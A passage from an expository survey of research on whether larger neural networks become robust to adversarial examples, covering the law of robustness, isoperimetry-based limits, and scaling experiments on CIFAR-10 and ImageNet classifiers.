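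This happens because training favours solutions with small weights, and a network can keep its weights small by sharing neurons between clusters. Suppose 25 clusters in 10,000 dimensions have centres in perpendicular directions, each 100 from the origin. Two neurons, one for all the "yes" clusters and one for all the "no" clusters, can label every centre correctly. But an attacker can move a "yes" input slightly away from every "yes" centre and slightly towards every "no" centre at once. The effects add up, so a change of length 20 flips the answer. A network with a separate neuron for each cluster, active only near that cluster, would withstand any change shorter than 50, but it needs much larger weights.

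The attack that Frei and colleagues construct depends only on how the data are distributed, so the same change works on many inputs and on separately trained networks. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) had earlier shown that even the training inputs can be easy to attack. That proof required the training inputs to be nearly perpendicular to each other, so there had to be fewer of them than dimensions.

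*Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) compared the law's minimum with what training produces in two simplified kinds of two-layer network.

In a random-features model, the weights inside the neurons stay fixed at random values, and training adjusts only how much each neuron's output counts towards the total. In a neural-tangent-kernel model, training adjusts the weights inside the neurons, but the model is a linear approximation of the network around its random starting weights. A real network behaves nearly the same as this approximation if training barely moves its weights.

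Bombari and colleagues measured sensitivity, which is the trained model's slope at a new input, multiplied by that input's length. If the sensitivity is 50, changing an input by 1% of its length can move the output by about 0.5. They call a model robust if its sensitivity stays bounded as the dataset and the number of dimensions grow.

For random features with noisy labels and most common choices of ψ, the fixed function inside each neuron, they proved that the sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6), however many neurons the model has. The law's lower bound, √(nd/p), falls towards zero as p grows, but the model's sensitivity does not. It depends on how much a small change to the new input alters its similarity to each training example, relative to how similar the training examples are to each other. Adding neurons increases both quantities in the same proportion, so the number of neurons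 cancels out.

For neural tangent kernels, they proved that if ψ is even (it gives the same output for x and −x), the sensitivity is at most about √(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor. Such a model becomes robust once p reaches roughly nd. The result also confirms the 2020 conjecture that some two-layer networks come close to the minimum, though for a slightly different measure of smoothness.

The choice of ψ seems to explain much of the difference between the two results. In experiments with 400 to 1,600 training examples, Bombari and colleagues tried both kinds of model with ψ(x) = x², which is even, and with tanh, an S-shaped function that is not. The sensitivity kept falling as either model grew with x², but levelled off in both with tanh. In the tangent-kernel model, it levelled off at about ten times the level seen with x². The same contrast appeared on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

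An even activation function has opposite slopes at x and −x, so its slope averages to zero across random neurons. A small change to an input then has much less effect on how similar that input is to the training examples. ReLU, the usual choice in practice, is not even and has an average slope of ½. The theorem about random features covers smoothed versions of ReLU.

The positive result applies only to small datasets, those without many more examples than dimensions. This is because it needs at least about as many neurons as training examples, and its proof allows no more neurons than about the number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 has about 16 times as many training examples as dimensions. Unlike real networks, neither model can learn new features, so the results don't establish whether a large modern network will be robust. They do show that meeting the law's size requirement doesn't guarantee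 robustness.

All of these results concern ordinary training. For adversarial training, Gao and colleagues proved that a wide enough network reaches a low error on attacked training inputs. The guarantee covers only the attack used during training, and the width needed may grow exponentially with the dimension. Still, the result favours Barak and Gleave's position over Branwen's.

### Whether it carries over to new inputs

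A network that fits its training data smoothly may still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between training error, smoothness and robustness on new data "a fantastic open problem".

Li and colleagues proved that protecting new inputs can take far more parameters than protecting the training set. If there is a gap between two classes of input, some smooth classifier resists every attack smaller than half the gap by comparing an input's distances to the two classes. But for the worst-case data, a network needs a number of parameters exponential in d to achieve a low error under attack, however small the changes an attacker can make. This is true even if a flat boundary separates the classes, so that a model with d + 1 parameters could label every unaltered input correctly. If the data vary in only k directions, the requirement is exponential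 in k instead.

The two requirements differ so much because a training set contains only n points to protect, while new inputs can fall anywhere in either class. Li and colleagues suggest that this explains why adversarially trained networks can reach nearly 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but do far worse on new ones. A worst-case theorem can't confirm that explanation, because real photographs may be much easier to separate. But if the explanation is right, networks a hundred times larger would still be far too small.

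Noise creates another gap between training data and new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, consider a model with Lipschitz constant L and training error R, and an attacker who may change each input by a length of up to r. The attack can raise the training error to at most (√R + Lr)², while the error on new data still can't fall below the noise level σ². The difference between the two errors under attack is therefore at least

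σ² − (√R + Lr)²

With one label in ten wrong, σ² is 0.36, as before. Suppose a model fits every label perfectly with L = 2. Its training error under changes of length 0.1 is at most 0.04, but its error on new inputs is at least 0.36. The model is robust around its training points, including the ones with wrong labels. A large network can therefore fit its training data as smoothly as the law describes and still do much worse on new inputs under attack.

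More and colleagues used this gap to derive a lower bound on L. For all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, they obtained the same n^(1/d) growth as Wu and colleagues. For only those functions with a limited error on new data under attack, the bound also depended on the attack radius r, and they present this dependence as their main new finding. But a larger r only lowers the bound, and any function that meets the theorem's conditions for some radius also meets them for a radius of zero, so one can infer little about the functions themselves from the dependence on r. The theorem also assumes squared error and doesn't involve the number of parameters, and the paper reports no experiments.

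Von Berg and colleagues connected the law more directly to new inputs. They replaced the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. This average covers the whole data distribution, not just the training set, and unlike the Lipschitz constant, it doesn't depend on the scale of the classifier's scores.

They proved that a classifier's average distance to the boundary is at most of order √(p/(nd)) if its training error is a fixed margin below the lowest error that any classifier in its family achieves on new data. The proof assumes that p is at least n and that the data are high-dimensional and satisfy isoperimetry. With n = 10,000 examples in d = 100 dimensions, and ignoring constants, the bound is about 0.1 for p = 10,000 parameters and about 1 for a million. This is again only an upper limit, and von Berg and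 colleagues leave open whether enough parameters will bring a trained classifier close to it.

They also measured the distance in networks of different widths, trained in the ordinary way until they fitted at least 99% of their training data. For each picture, they increased the size of an attack until the network changed its answer. The average distance grew with width on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Width helped less when they trained networks on artificial data that were more spread out and so had weaker isoperimetry.

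These measurements support Branwen's expectation that size helps even without adversarial training, but the average distance to the decision boundary levelled off in the wider networks. Von Berg and colleagues expected this, because even the best possible classifier can keep pictures only a limited distance from its boundary. However, the fully connected networks labelled only about half of new CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so they were far from the best possible. Many pictures may also lie much closer to the boundary than the average, and a stronger attack might have found shorter distances.

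The eight-layer networks in the CIFAR-10 comparison had between about 1.2 million and 36 million parameters. With an effective dimension of 20, the law would require about a million parameters, so all of the networks would have been large enough. If all 3,072 raw values were counted as dimensions, it would require about 154 million, more than any of the networks had.

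## The argument that high-dimensional data make some errors unavoidable

Under the law of robustness, a large enough network could be smooth. But other researchers have used isoperimetry to argue that a classifier of any size will have adversarial examples if it makes even a few ordinary mistakes.

### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. The labels contain no noise, and a classifier that checked whether the point's distance from the centre was above 1.15 would never be wrong.

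In 500 dimensions, a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. But a search along the surface of the inner sphere, starting from random points, found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18. That is very close for this sphere, where the nearest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The correct answer stayed the same because the search never left the sphere.

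Mistakes can be both rare and close to most points because the first coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere is usually near zero. It roughly follows a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045. One point in 100 has a first coordinate above 0.104, which is 2.33 standard deviations. If the classifier gets exactly those points wrong, its errors form a cap around one pole of the sphere. Moving a typical point about 0.10 towards the pole takes it into the cap, and a move of 0.21 is enough for 99% of all points.

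No other arrangement of the errors keeps them farther away on average. An older theorem about spheres shows that, among all sets covering 1% of the surface, a cap has the greatest average distance from a random point. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

z/√d

where d is the number of dimensions and z is the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds with a probability equal to the error rate.

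| Error rate | z | 500 dimensions | 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 picture) | 200,000 (an ImageNet photograph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.104 | 0.042 | 0.005 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.008 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 0.213 | 0.086 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 6.36 | 0.284 | 0.115 | 0.014 |

If real data were like this, scale could still help by lowering the error rate, but very slowly. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% would move the errors only 60% farther away, and doubling the distance would require cutting it from 1% to about 1 in 600,000. Going from 500 dimensions to 3,072 at the same error rate brings the errors 2.5 times closer, and making up for that would require cutting the error rate from 1% to about 4 in a billion.

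The formula does not include the number of parameters, which also made little difference in the experiments. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, with about half a million to 29 million parameters. At any given error rate, all three designs had errors at nearly the same distance, close to the maximum that the theorem allows. A larger network would therefore have had to make fewer mistakes to increase that distance much.

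The formula sets no limit for a classifier that makes no mistakes, and Gilmer and colleagues trained one. Their classifier squared 1,000 weighted sums of the input values and added up the results. With an unlimited supply of fresh training points, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples on either sphere. With only a million training points, its estimated error rate was below 1 in 10 billion, but its boundary was wrong along most of the 500 directions and adversarial examples existed. When they started training from a perfect boundary, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, because training reduces the average loss without limiting the worst-case loss.

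### Versions for other kinds of data

The argument works for any distribution with isoperimetry. Let f(x) be the distance from an input x to the nearest error. Moving x by some amount changes this distance by at most that amount, so f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and isoperimetry makes it nearly constant. Since f is zero on every error, it can't be large on the other inputs if 1% of inputs are errors. In 500 dimensions, with an isoperimetry constant of 1, the average distance is at most 0.146, not far above the exact value of 0.104 for the sphere.

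Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a theorem of this kind for a wide range of distributions. The change an attacker needs is of order √(ln(1/error)/d), where d is the number of dimensions, so errors stay far from typical inputs only if the error rate is exponentially small in d. The theorem also covers attackers who replace whole parts of an input made of many independent parts, though the pixels of an image are far from independent. With 10,000 parts and an error rate of 1%, replacing 304 of them (3%) is enough to cause an error on 99% of inputs. With a million parts, it takes about 3,040 (0.3%).

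Two other theorems apply even to classifiers that make no ordinary mistakes. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, assumed that no class is too dense anywhere. Suppose a class on a 500-dimensional sphere is nowhere more than twice as dense as it would be if its points were spread evenly, and the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere to that class. Then at least 90% of the class's points are either already mislabeled or can be relabeled by moving them 0.1. They proved a similar result for pictures whose pixel values range from 0 to 1, but it is much weaker when the change to each pixel is limited separately, as it is in most experiments.

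*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes that a smooth function generates the images from k random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve. If that function has a Lipschitz constant of L and no class makes up more than half of the data, over 80% of images lie within a distance of 2L of an image that the classifier labels differently. With suitable scaling, images typically have a length of about √k. If L = 1, a distance of 2L is then about a fifth of an image's typical length for k = 100 and a fiftieth for k = 10,000.

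Both theorems count every change of label, including correct ones. Suppose the two classes are the northern and southern halves of a sphere. In high dimensions nearly every point lies close to the equator, so a small move can carry it across. A perfect classifier then changes its label, but the correct label has changed too, so the classifier has made no error.

### Whether real images are like this

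Gilmer and colleagues doubted that their bound carries over to real images, and tested it on MNIST's handwritten digits. To look for a set of errors as far as possible from most digits, they marked off the most extreme 1% along the direction in which the digits vary most. The average digit was 6.59 away from this set. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, although the geometry of the data allowed them to be much farther away. An adversarially trained network had twice the error rate, 1.4%, but the nearest errors that attacks found were about 5.0 away.

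Later studies measured how much vulnerability the data make unavoidable. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched for a region that contains as many pictures as a real classifier gets wrong and gains as few as possible when expanded by the attacker's budget. On CIFAR-10, with the usual budget of 8 brightness levels, they found a region that held 14% of pictures before expansion and 29% after, so a classifier that erred only in the original region would fail on 29% of pictures under attack. A real adversarially trained network with a similar ordinary error rate failed on 53%. On MNIST the gap was small, 8.3% against 10.7%.

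A better search can only lower these figures, because it may find a region that expands less. For classifiers with an ordinary error rate of about 5% on CIFAR-10, the 2019 method put the highest possible robust accuracy at about 82%. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, raised this estimate to above 93% by searching among regions with a single flat boundary. They concluded that the geometry of the pictures is not the main reason classifiers are vulnerable.

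*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) argues that these estimates are too optimistic because they ignore the labels. The region that expands least may lie deep inside one class, among pictures that any sensible classifier gets right. Real classifiers tend to err on pictures that people also label inconsistently. When Zhang and Evans searched only among regions with many inconsistently labeled pictures, the limit on robust accuracy was much lower. That limit applies only to classifiers that keep making errors on such pictures, so it describes what current training is likely to achieve more than what the data allow.

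Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out what data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. To be safe from changes of size 0.1, an input must lie at least 0.1 inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class. In high dimensions, very little of a region is that far from its edge. In 500 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.9 takes up only about 1 part in 10²³ of a ball of radius 1. A useful robust classifier can therefore exist only if the classes occupy tiny parts of the space. If these parts are also far enough apart, a classifier can be robust by assigning each part and its surroundings to the right class.

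In one of their examples, two classes of points lie on a sphere. The first class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point, and its density increases without limit near that point. The second is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee here because it doesn't cover a class with unlimited density. A classifier with a flat boundary resists most small attacks. A move of 0.01 along the sphere can reach the boundary from only about 10% of the first class and, in high dimensions, from almost none of the second.

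Photographs plausibly occupy small regions too, since people recognise them reliably despite small changes. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists for such data, but their general result doesn't show how to train one or how large a network it would take.

Raw dimension also matters less than the table suggests. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST's digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels, which raises the dimension without adding information. They proved that the smallest change able to fool every classifier grows in proportion to the length of the picture. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072. Classifiers were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. CIFAR-10 pictures vary in many more ways, which suggests that vulnerability depends on effective dimension.

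A low effective dimension can cause a different problem. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) pointed out that when data vary in few directions, an attacker can move an input away from the data in many other directions, to places the training examples didn't cover. Fawzi and colleagues proved that if a classifier first replaces each input with the nearest possible image, it can withstand changes in any direction at least half as large as those it withstands among real images. This requires an exact description of which images are possible, and nobody has one for photographs.

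One version of the argument holds for any picture. Random Gaussian noise has isoperimetry, so copies of a picture with this noise added have it too. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives an example for a linear classifier. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of a picture's 3,072 values moves the picture by about 5.5. If the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, some change of length 0.23 to the original picture also causes an error. For other classifiers, isoperimetry guarantees only that half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and the original may be farther away.

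### More parameters or fewer mistakes

Both this argument and the law of robustness rely on isoperimetry, and under both, robustness is harder to achieve as the dimension rises. If the effective dimension of photographs is 40 instead of 2,000, the law requires one-fiftieth as many parameters, and for a given error rate, the nearest error can be about seven times as far from a typical photograph.

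They seem to conflict over what a larger network can achieve at the same error rate. Under the law, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant falls to about 1 when the network has about nd parameters. But errors on new inputs imply a second lower bound. Suppose a classifier's score averages 1 above the threshold on a 500-dimensional class with an isoperimetry constant of 1, and 1% of the class falls below the threshold. By the isoperimetry inequality, the Lipschitz constant must then be at least 6.9, however many parameters the network has. For the constant to be 1, the network would have to misclassify fewer than 1 input in 10¹⁰⁰. On such data, Branwen's prediction could come true only if larger networks also became almost perfectly accurate.

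On real images, the error rate does not yet seem to limit robustness. Adversarial training moved the digit network's errors about four times as far from the images, even though the network made more ordinary mistakes, and the CIFAR-10 estimates suggest similar gains are possible there. These results fit Barak and Gleave's view that the training method matters more than size alone.

A network may still need to be large to eliminate its last few errors. In 2,000 dimensions, the squaring network needs at least 2,000 neurons, or about 4 million parameters, to separate the two spheres perfectly. Gilmer and colleagues trained one with half as many neurons. Its estimated error rate on the outer sphere was 1 in a billion, too low for an ordinary test to detect, but their theorem implies that a typical point still lay within about 0.17 of an error.

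## Image classifiers: robustness measured against size

Image classifiers provide the most direct test of whether vulnerability shrinks with size, because researchers can train one design at many sizes and attack every version the same way. The results depend heavily on whether the networks were adversarially trained.

### Size with and without adversarial training

Kurakin and colleagues made one of the first such comparisons in 2016. They took Inception v3, a network that labels ImageNet photographs, and multiplied the number of filters in every convolution by factors from 0.5 to 2. The parameter count grows roughly with the square of that factor, so the largest version had about 16 times as many parameters as the smallest. They trained two networks of each size, one normally and the other against one-step attacks.

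Larger networks were also more accurate on unaltered photographs. To separate the two effects, Kurakin and colleagues divided each network's accuracy under attack by its ordinary accuracy. A ratio of 1 means the attack did not reduce accuracy. Among the normally trained networks, the ratio peaked at an intermediate size. The researchers suggested that the largest networks had begun to overfit.

Among the adversarially trained networks, the ratio kept rising with size. Under one-step attacks, it came close to 1 in networks with twice the usual number of filters. Under attacks that take many small steps, it also tended to rise with size, with some exceptions, but it did not come near 1 for any network.

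A ratio above 1 would be a sign of a faulty measurement. In another experiment, a network trained on a one-step attack that uses the correct label scored 88.7% on attacked photographs and only 76.6% on clean ones. The attack changed each picture so predictably that the network could learn to infer the label from the change. Kurakin and colleagues therefore measured the effect of size with an attack that does not use the correct label.

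They also tried training on many-step attacks, but it didn't help, and they thought much larger networks might be necessary. Within about a year, other researchers had made this kind of training work on small images, and it has since become the standard method on CIFAR-10.

### Weak returns to compute on CIFAR-10

Between 2018 and 2023, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71%, and the best models were often very large networks from industrial laboratories. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) studied how much additional compute could raise robust accuracy further. They adversarially trained 320 WideResNets, a common type of convolutional network, in four sizes from 36 million to 266 million parameters. They also varied the loss, the length of training and the number of attack steps used in training, and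 gave some of the networks a million extra generated images.

They tested every network with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. They then divided the range of training compute into 19 bands, picked the most robust network in each band and fitted the formula

robust accuracy = C × (training compute)^α

The exponent α was 0.01. Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies robust accuracy by about 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 90% would take more than 10^17 times as much compute. Because the published exponent is rounded, the multiple could be as low as 10^12 or as high as 10^35, but nobody could supply even the lowest amount. Debenedetti and colleagues contrasted this with ordinary training, where earlier researchers had found that performance improves much faster with compute.

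This formula is a poor guide to the limits of scale. The best of the 320 networks reached 60.14%, about 11 points below the record at the time. When Debenedetti and colleagues followed a published recipe that had produced 63.58%, they got 59.92% and could not find out why. By their formula, closing that gap with compute alone would take hundreds of times as much compute. Unidentified details of the training method therefore mattered more than any difference in compute they tested.

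The networks may also have had too little data to benefit from their size. Robustness improved faster with compute among the networks trained on the million extra images, and parameter count explained more of the variation in their robustness.

### Fitting model size and data together

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used far more data. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They generated enough images that each network trained on nearly every one only once. They also varied the quality of the images, measured by a score that compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones.

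They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the performance of larger models from measurements on smaller ones:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The loss combines performance on clean and attacked images. A, B, E, α and β are fitted to the measurements, and B and E depend on image quality. The formula accurately predicted the losses of networks trained on two datasets that the researchers had not used to fit it.

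Under this formula, adding parameters can shrink only the first term. A network of unlimited size trained on a fixed number of images would still have a loss of B/D^β + E. For high-quality images, the best use of ten times as much compute is to make the network about 3.0 times larger and the training set about 3.3 times larger.

By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%, was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network with 79 million parameters on more pictures, and it reached 71.59%. Their largest network, with roughly 365 million parameters, set a new record of 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on clean pictures. They trained it on 500 million samples drawn from the real pictures and about 300 million generated ones.

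The law of robustness relates parameters to data too, but it doesn't explain these results. If CIFAR-10 pictures have an effective dimension of 20, a smooth fit to 300 million noisy examples would require about 6 billion parameters, about 16 times as many as the record network had. The 267-million-parameter network was trained on fewer pictures, so it was closer to the law's requirement, yet it was less robust. This doesn't refute the law, because a network trained on most of its pictures only once or twice is unlikely to fit the noise in their labels.

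### A predicted ceiling near 90%

The term E doesn't shrink as N and D grow, so the formula implies a limit to robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues put this limit near 90% for perfect generated pictures. Training a network to approach the limit, and so match human performance, would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations. They calculated that this would take 25,000 high-end processors 3,000 years. Training the record network took a little over 10^21 operations, about a billionth as many.

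If the best network size kept growing at the fitted rate, a network trained with 10^30 operations would have several trillion parameters. The law of robustness predicts that a smooth fit to CIFAR-10's 50,000 real training pictures needs only about a million parameters, but it doesn't cover accuracy on new pictures under attack.

The ceiling depends on the form of the fitted curve. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simple power law, which has no term like E, so it can fall towards zero. For one set of generated pictures, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 operations. The two formulas with a floor give a lowest possible loss of 0.55 and 0.56 for the same pictures. All three fit the measurements from existing networks reasonably well, so those measurements can't establish whether a floor exists.

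### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

Human judgments provide better evidence for a ceiling. An adversarial example is supposed to change the model's answer without changing the correct answer. Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that attacks on a very robust network often change the correct answer too, because getting the network to classify a horse as a bird may require drawing something that looks like a bird.

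Their record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these pictures, and the three people also said whether they were confident in each answer. The people then labelled the originals. All three people did worse on the attacked versions, by about 25% on average.

The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so confidently. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The others showed no clear object.

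Assuming people would label the remaining 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the ceiling from the scaling law. The invalid pictures alone make up 7.3% of the test set. The other human errors were on pictures that at least some labellers could still recognise.

Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap between them stays at about 17 points. Invalid pictures therefore make 100% an unrealistic target on this test, but they don't account for the gap.

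The agreement between the two ceilings may be partly coincidence. The sample was only three members of one research team, who saw pictures altered to fool one particular network. Earlier experiments had found that attacks on more robust networks fool people more often. As networks improve, attacks on them may therefore cause people to misclassify more pictures, which might lower the highest score anyone could reach on this test.

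### Where the CIFAR-10 record stands

The record has risen only a little since then. *VanillaBench* reports that in July 2026 the most robust model on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, scored 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on clean pictures. A chart caption in *VanillaBench* gives the top score as 64%, but that doesn't match the leaderboard's entries or the results of Bartoldson and colleagues. The leading model is a WideResNet with the same depth and width as Bartoldson and colleagues' record network. The leaderboard's CIFAR-10 entries date from 2018 to 2024.

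Making a model robust also still lowers its accuracy on clean pictures. The best normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier scores 99.5% on them, and the most robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes. The best normally trained models had already passed 99% by 2019.

Vision transformers have reached almost the same robust accuracy as WideResNets. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained two sizes on a mixture of real pictures and 50 million generated ones. Their experiments allow a rough comparison between making a network larger and training it for longer:

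| Network | Length of training | Compute, relative to the first row | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2,000 epochs | 1 | 71.31% |
| Larger | 2,000 epochs | about 3.3 | 72.17% |
| Smaller | 6,000 epochs | 3 | 72.52% |
| Larger | 10,000 epochs | about 16 | 74.97% |

An epoch here is a fixed amount of training, and the compute column is an estimate based on the training speeds that Wu and colleagues report. For about the same extra compute, the larger network gained 0.9 points and the longer training gained 1.2, so size helped, but no more than other uses of the same compute. The smaller network also outperformed the 267-million-parameter WideResNet, though it had only about a third as many parameters.

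### A billion parameters on ImageNet

Experiments on CIFAR-10 can't test the best-known prediction from the law of robustness, Bubeck and Sellke's estimate that a robust ImageNet classifier would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained a vision transformer with 1.013 billion parameters on about 1.3 billion captioned web images. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet was 71.0% against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 4 brightness levels. The best earlier network in their comparison had 197 million parameters and scored 59.6%.

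Adversarial training on that scale would normally take too much compute. To reduce it, the researchers trained mostly on shrunken images with one-step or two-step attacks, then switched to full-sized images and three-step attacks for a short final stage. The largest network took about 12 times as much compute as the previous best, and they estimated that it would have taken about 250 times as much without these changes.

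The higher score came from a combination of more parameters, more images and longer training. Smaller experiments partly separate their effects. In the table, "Base", "Large" and "Huge" are standard vision transformer sizes. Base has about 87 million parameters and Large has about 307 million. The table gives robust accuracy under a 20-step attack, which is somewhat weaker than AutoAttack.

| Network | Different pictures in the training set | Pictures shown, with repeats | Robust accuracy |
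|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.28 million | 294 million | 52.5% |
| Large | 1.28 million | 294 million | 54.7% |
| Huge | 1.28 million | 294 million | 54.9% |
| Large | about 14 million | 294 million | 56.1% |
| Large | about 14 million | 827 million | 58.3% |
| Huge | about 14 million | 827 million | 60.5% |
| Large | about 400 million | 2.6 billion | 62.2% |
| Huge | about 1.3 billion | 5.2 billion | 68.2% |

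Going from the Large network to the Huge one added only 0.2 points of accuracy with the standard 1.28 million training photographs, but 2.2 points with about 14 million and longer training. Wang and colleagues concluded that larger networks need larger training sets to show their advantage. With the network and the amount of training unchanged, a more varied training set raised the Large network's accuracy from 54.7% to 56.1%. The Large network trained on 400 million pictures scored 7.5 points higher than the one trained on the smallest set, with no additional parameters.

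Adversarial training at this scale also protected the billion-parameter network against kinds of change it had not trained on. Training set a limit on how much each pixel value could change. When tests instead limited the total length of the change, the network scored 70.4%, about 14 points above the previous best among networks trained in the same way. When they limited the sum of all the changes, it scored 46.7%, about 13 points above the previous best.

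These results neither confirm nor refute the prediction. The network is 10 to 100 times smaller than Bubeck and Sellke's range, and attacks still defeat it on about 15% of the photographs that it otherwise labels correctly. But Bubeck and Sellke never specified what robust accuracy would count as success, so a billion parameters are enough if the standard is 71% and too few if it is 83%. The results don't refute the lower estimate of 560 million parameters either, which uses the measured dimension of 40, because it too is only a minimum.

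The estimate also depends on the size of the training set. For 1.3 billion images and Bubeck and Sellke's effective dimension of 2,000, the law would require 2.6 trillion parameters, making the network about 2,600 times too small. This shortfall is almost a hundred times larger than in the original estimate, which used 14 million images. If a shortage of parameters were the main cause of fragility, networks trained on so many more images should not have become so much more robust.

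A better test would apply the same method to networks with 10 billion and 100 billion parameters and keep the data fixed. A sharp rise in robust accuracy somewhere in that range would support the prediction. The Huge network and the billion-parameter one trained on the same images, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose by only 1.2 points between them, from 69.8% to 71.0%.

### Larger networks without adversarial training

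Branwen expected size to help even with ordinary training. The most encouraging evidence for this comes from Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 existing vision models with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters, nearly all of them without adversarial training. The average attack success rate followed the line

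attack success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(number of parameters)

in percentage points. Each tenfold increase in size therefore lowered it by about 13 points. The line gives 42% for a network with 26 million parameters and 14% for the largest model in the sample.

Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted a formula that includes the amount of training data. In this formula, each tenfold increase in parameters accounts for 12.5 points, and each tenfold increase in data accounts for half a point. This split is uncertain because parameters and data tend to rise together in the sample. How carefully developers chose the data also seemed to matter. The most robust model, which attacks defeated 10.3% of the time, was trained on 142 million selected pictures, and models trained on about 155 times as many did slightly worse.

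None of this measures resistance to an attacker who searches for the worst possible change. The tests fell into six groups:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- two sets of geometric patterns laid over the picture
- pictures with added objects
- corruptions such as noise and blur
- drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the object

The researchers applied these changes without looking inside the model or searching for the most harmful ones, and they left attacks that use the model's gradients to later work. Such attacks are far more harmful, and one reduced the accuracy of Kurakin and colleagues' normally trained network to 1.8%.

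The line reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters, which falls within the 10 billion to 100 billion that Bubeck and Sellke predicted. The agreement is probably a coincidence. That size is 12 times that of the largest model in the sample. An attack success rate can't fall below zero, so the straight line must bend at some point, and the data don't show where. Even a model with a perfect score on all six groups of tests could fail on nearly every picture when attacked directly.

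Part of the same research suggests that training matters more than size. Zimmerli and colleagues covered pictures with one of the geometric patterns and asked six people to label them. The people were right more than 93% of the time, even with the strongest pattern. ResNet50, an older network with about 26 million parameters, did badly even with the faintest one. After three more epochs of training, with such patterns on half of the pictures, the same network came close to human performance without gaining any parameters. Its robustness carried over to patterns of other shapes but not to patterns in new colours.

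### How much data robustness needs

More training images improved robustness in nearly all of these experiments. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, proved that for some tasks no other improvement can make up for a lack of data.

In their example, every coordinate of an input except the last is randomly +1 or −1. A secret rule assigns a label, "yes" or "no", to each combination of these coordinates. The last coordinate is a tiny number, positive for "yes" and negative for "no". An ordinary classifier can always determine the label correctly from the last coordinate, but an attacker can set that coordinate to zero with a tiny change. A robust classifier must instead apply the secret rule to the other coordinates.

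Suppose there are 17 coordinates and 1,024 training examples. The first 16 coordinates can form 65,536 combinations, so the examples reveal the rule for at most 1 in 64 of them. For the rest, the classifier can only guess, and its robust accuracy stays below 51%. A perfectly robust classifier exists, and a large enough network could represent it, but the training data don't contain the information needed to find it, however many parameters the network has. The labels contain no noise, so the law of robustness sets no minimum size for this task.

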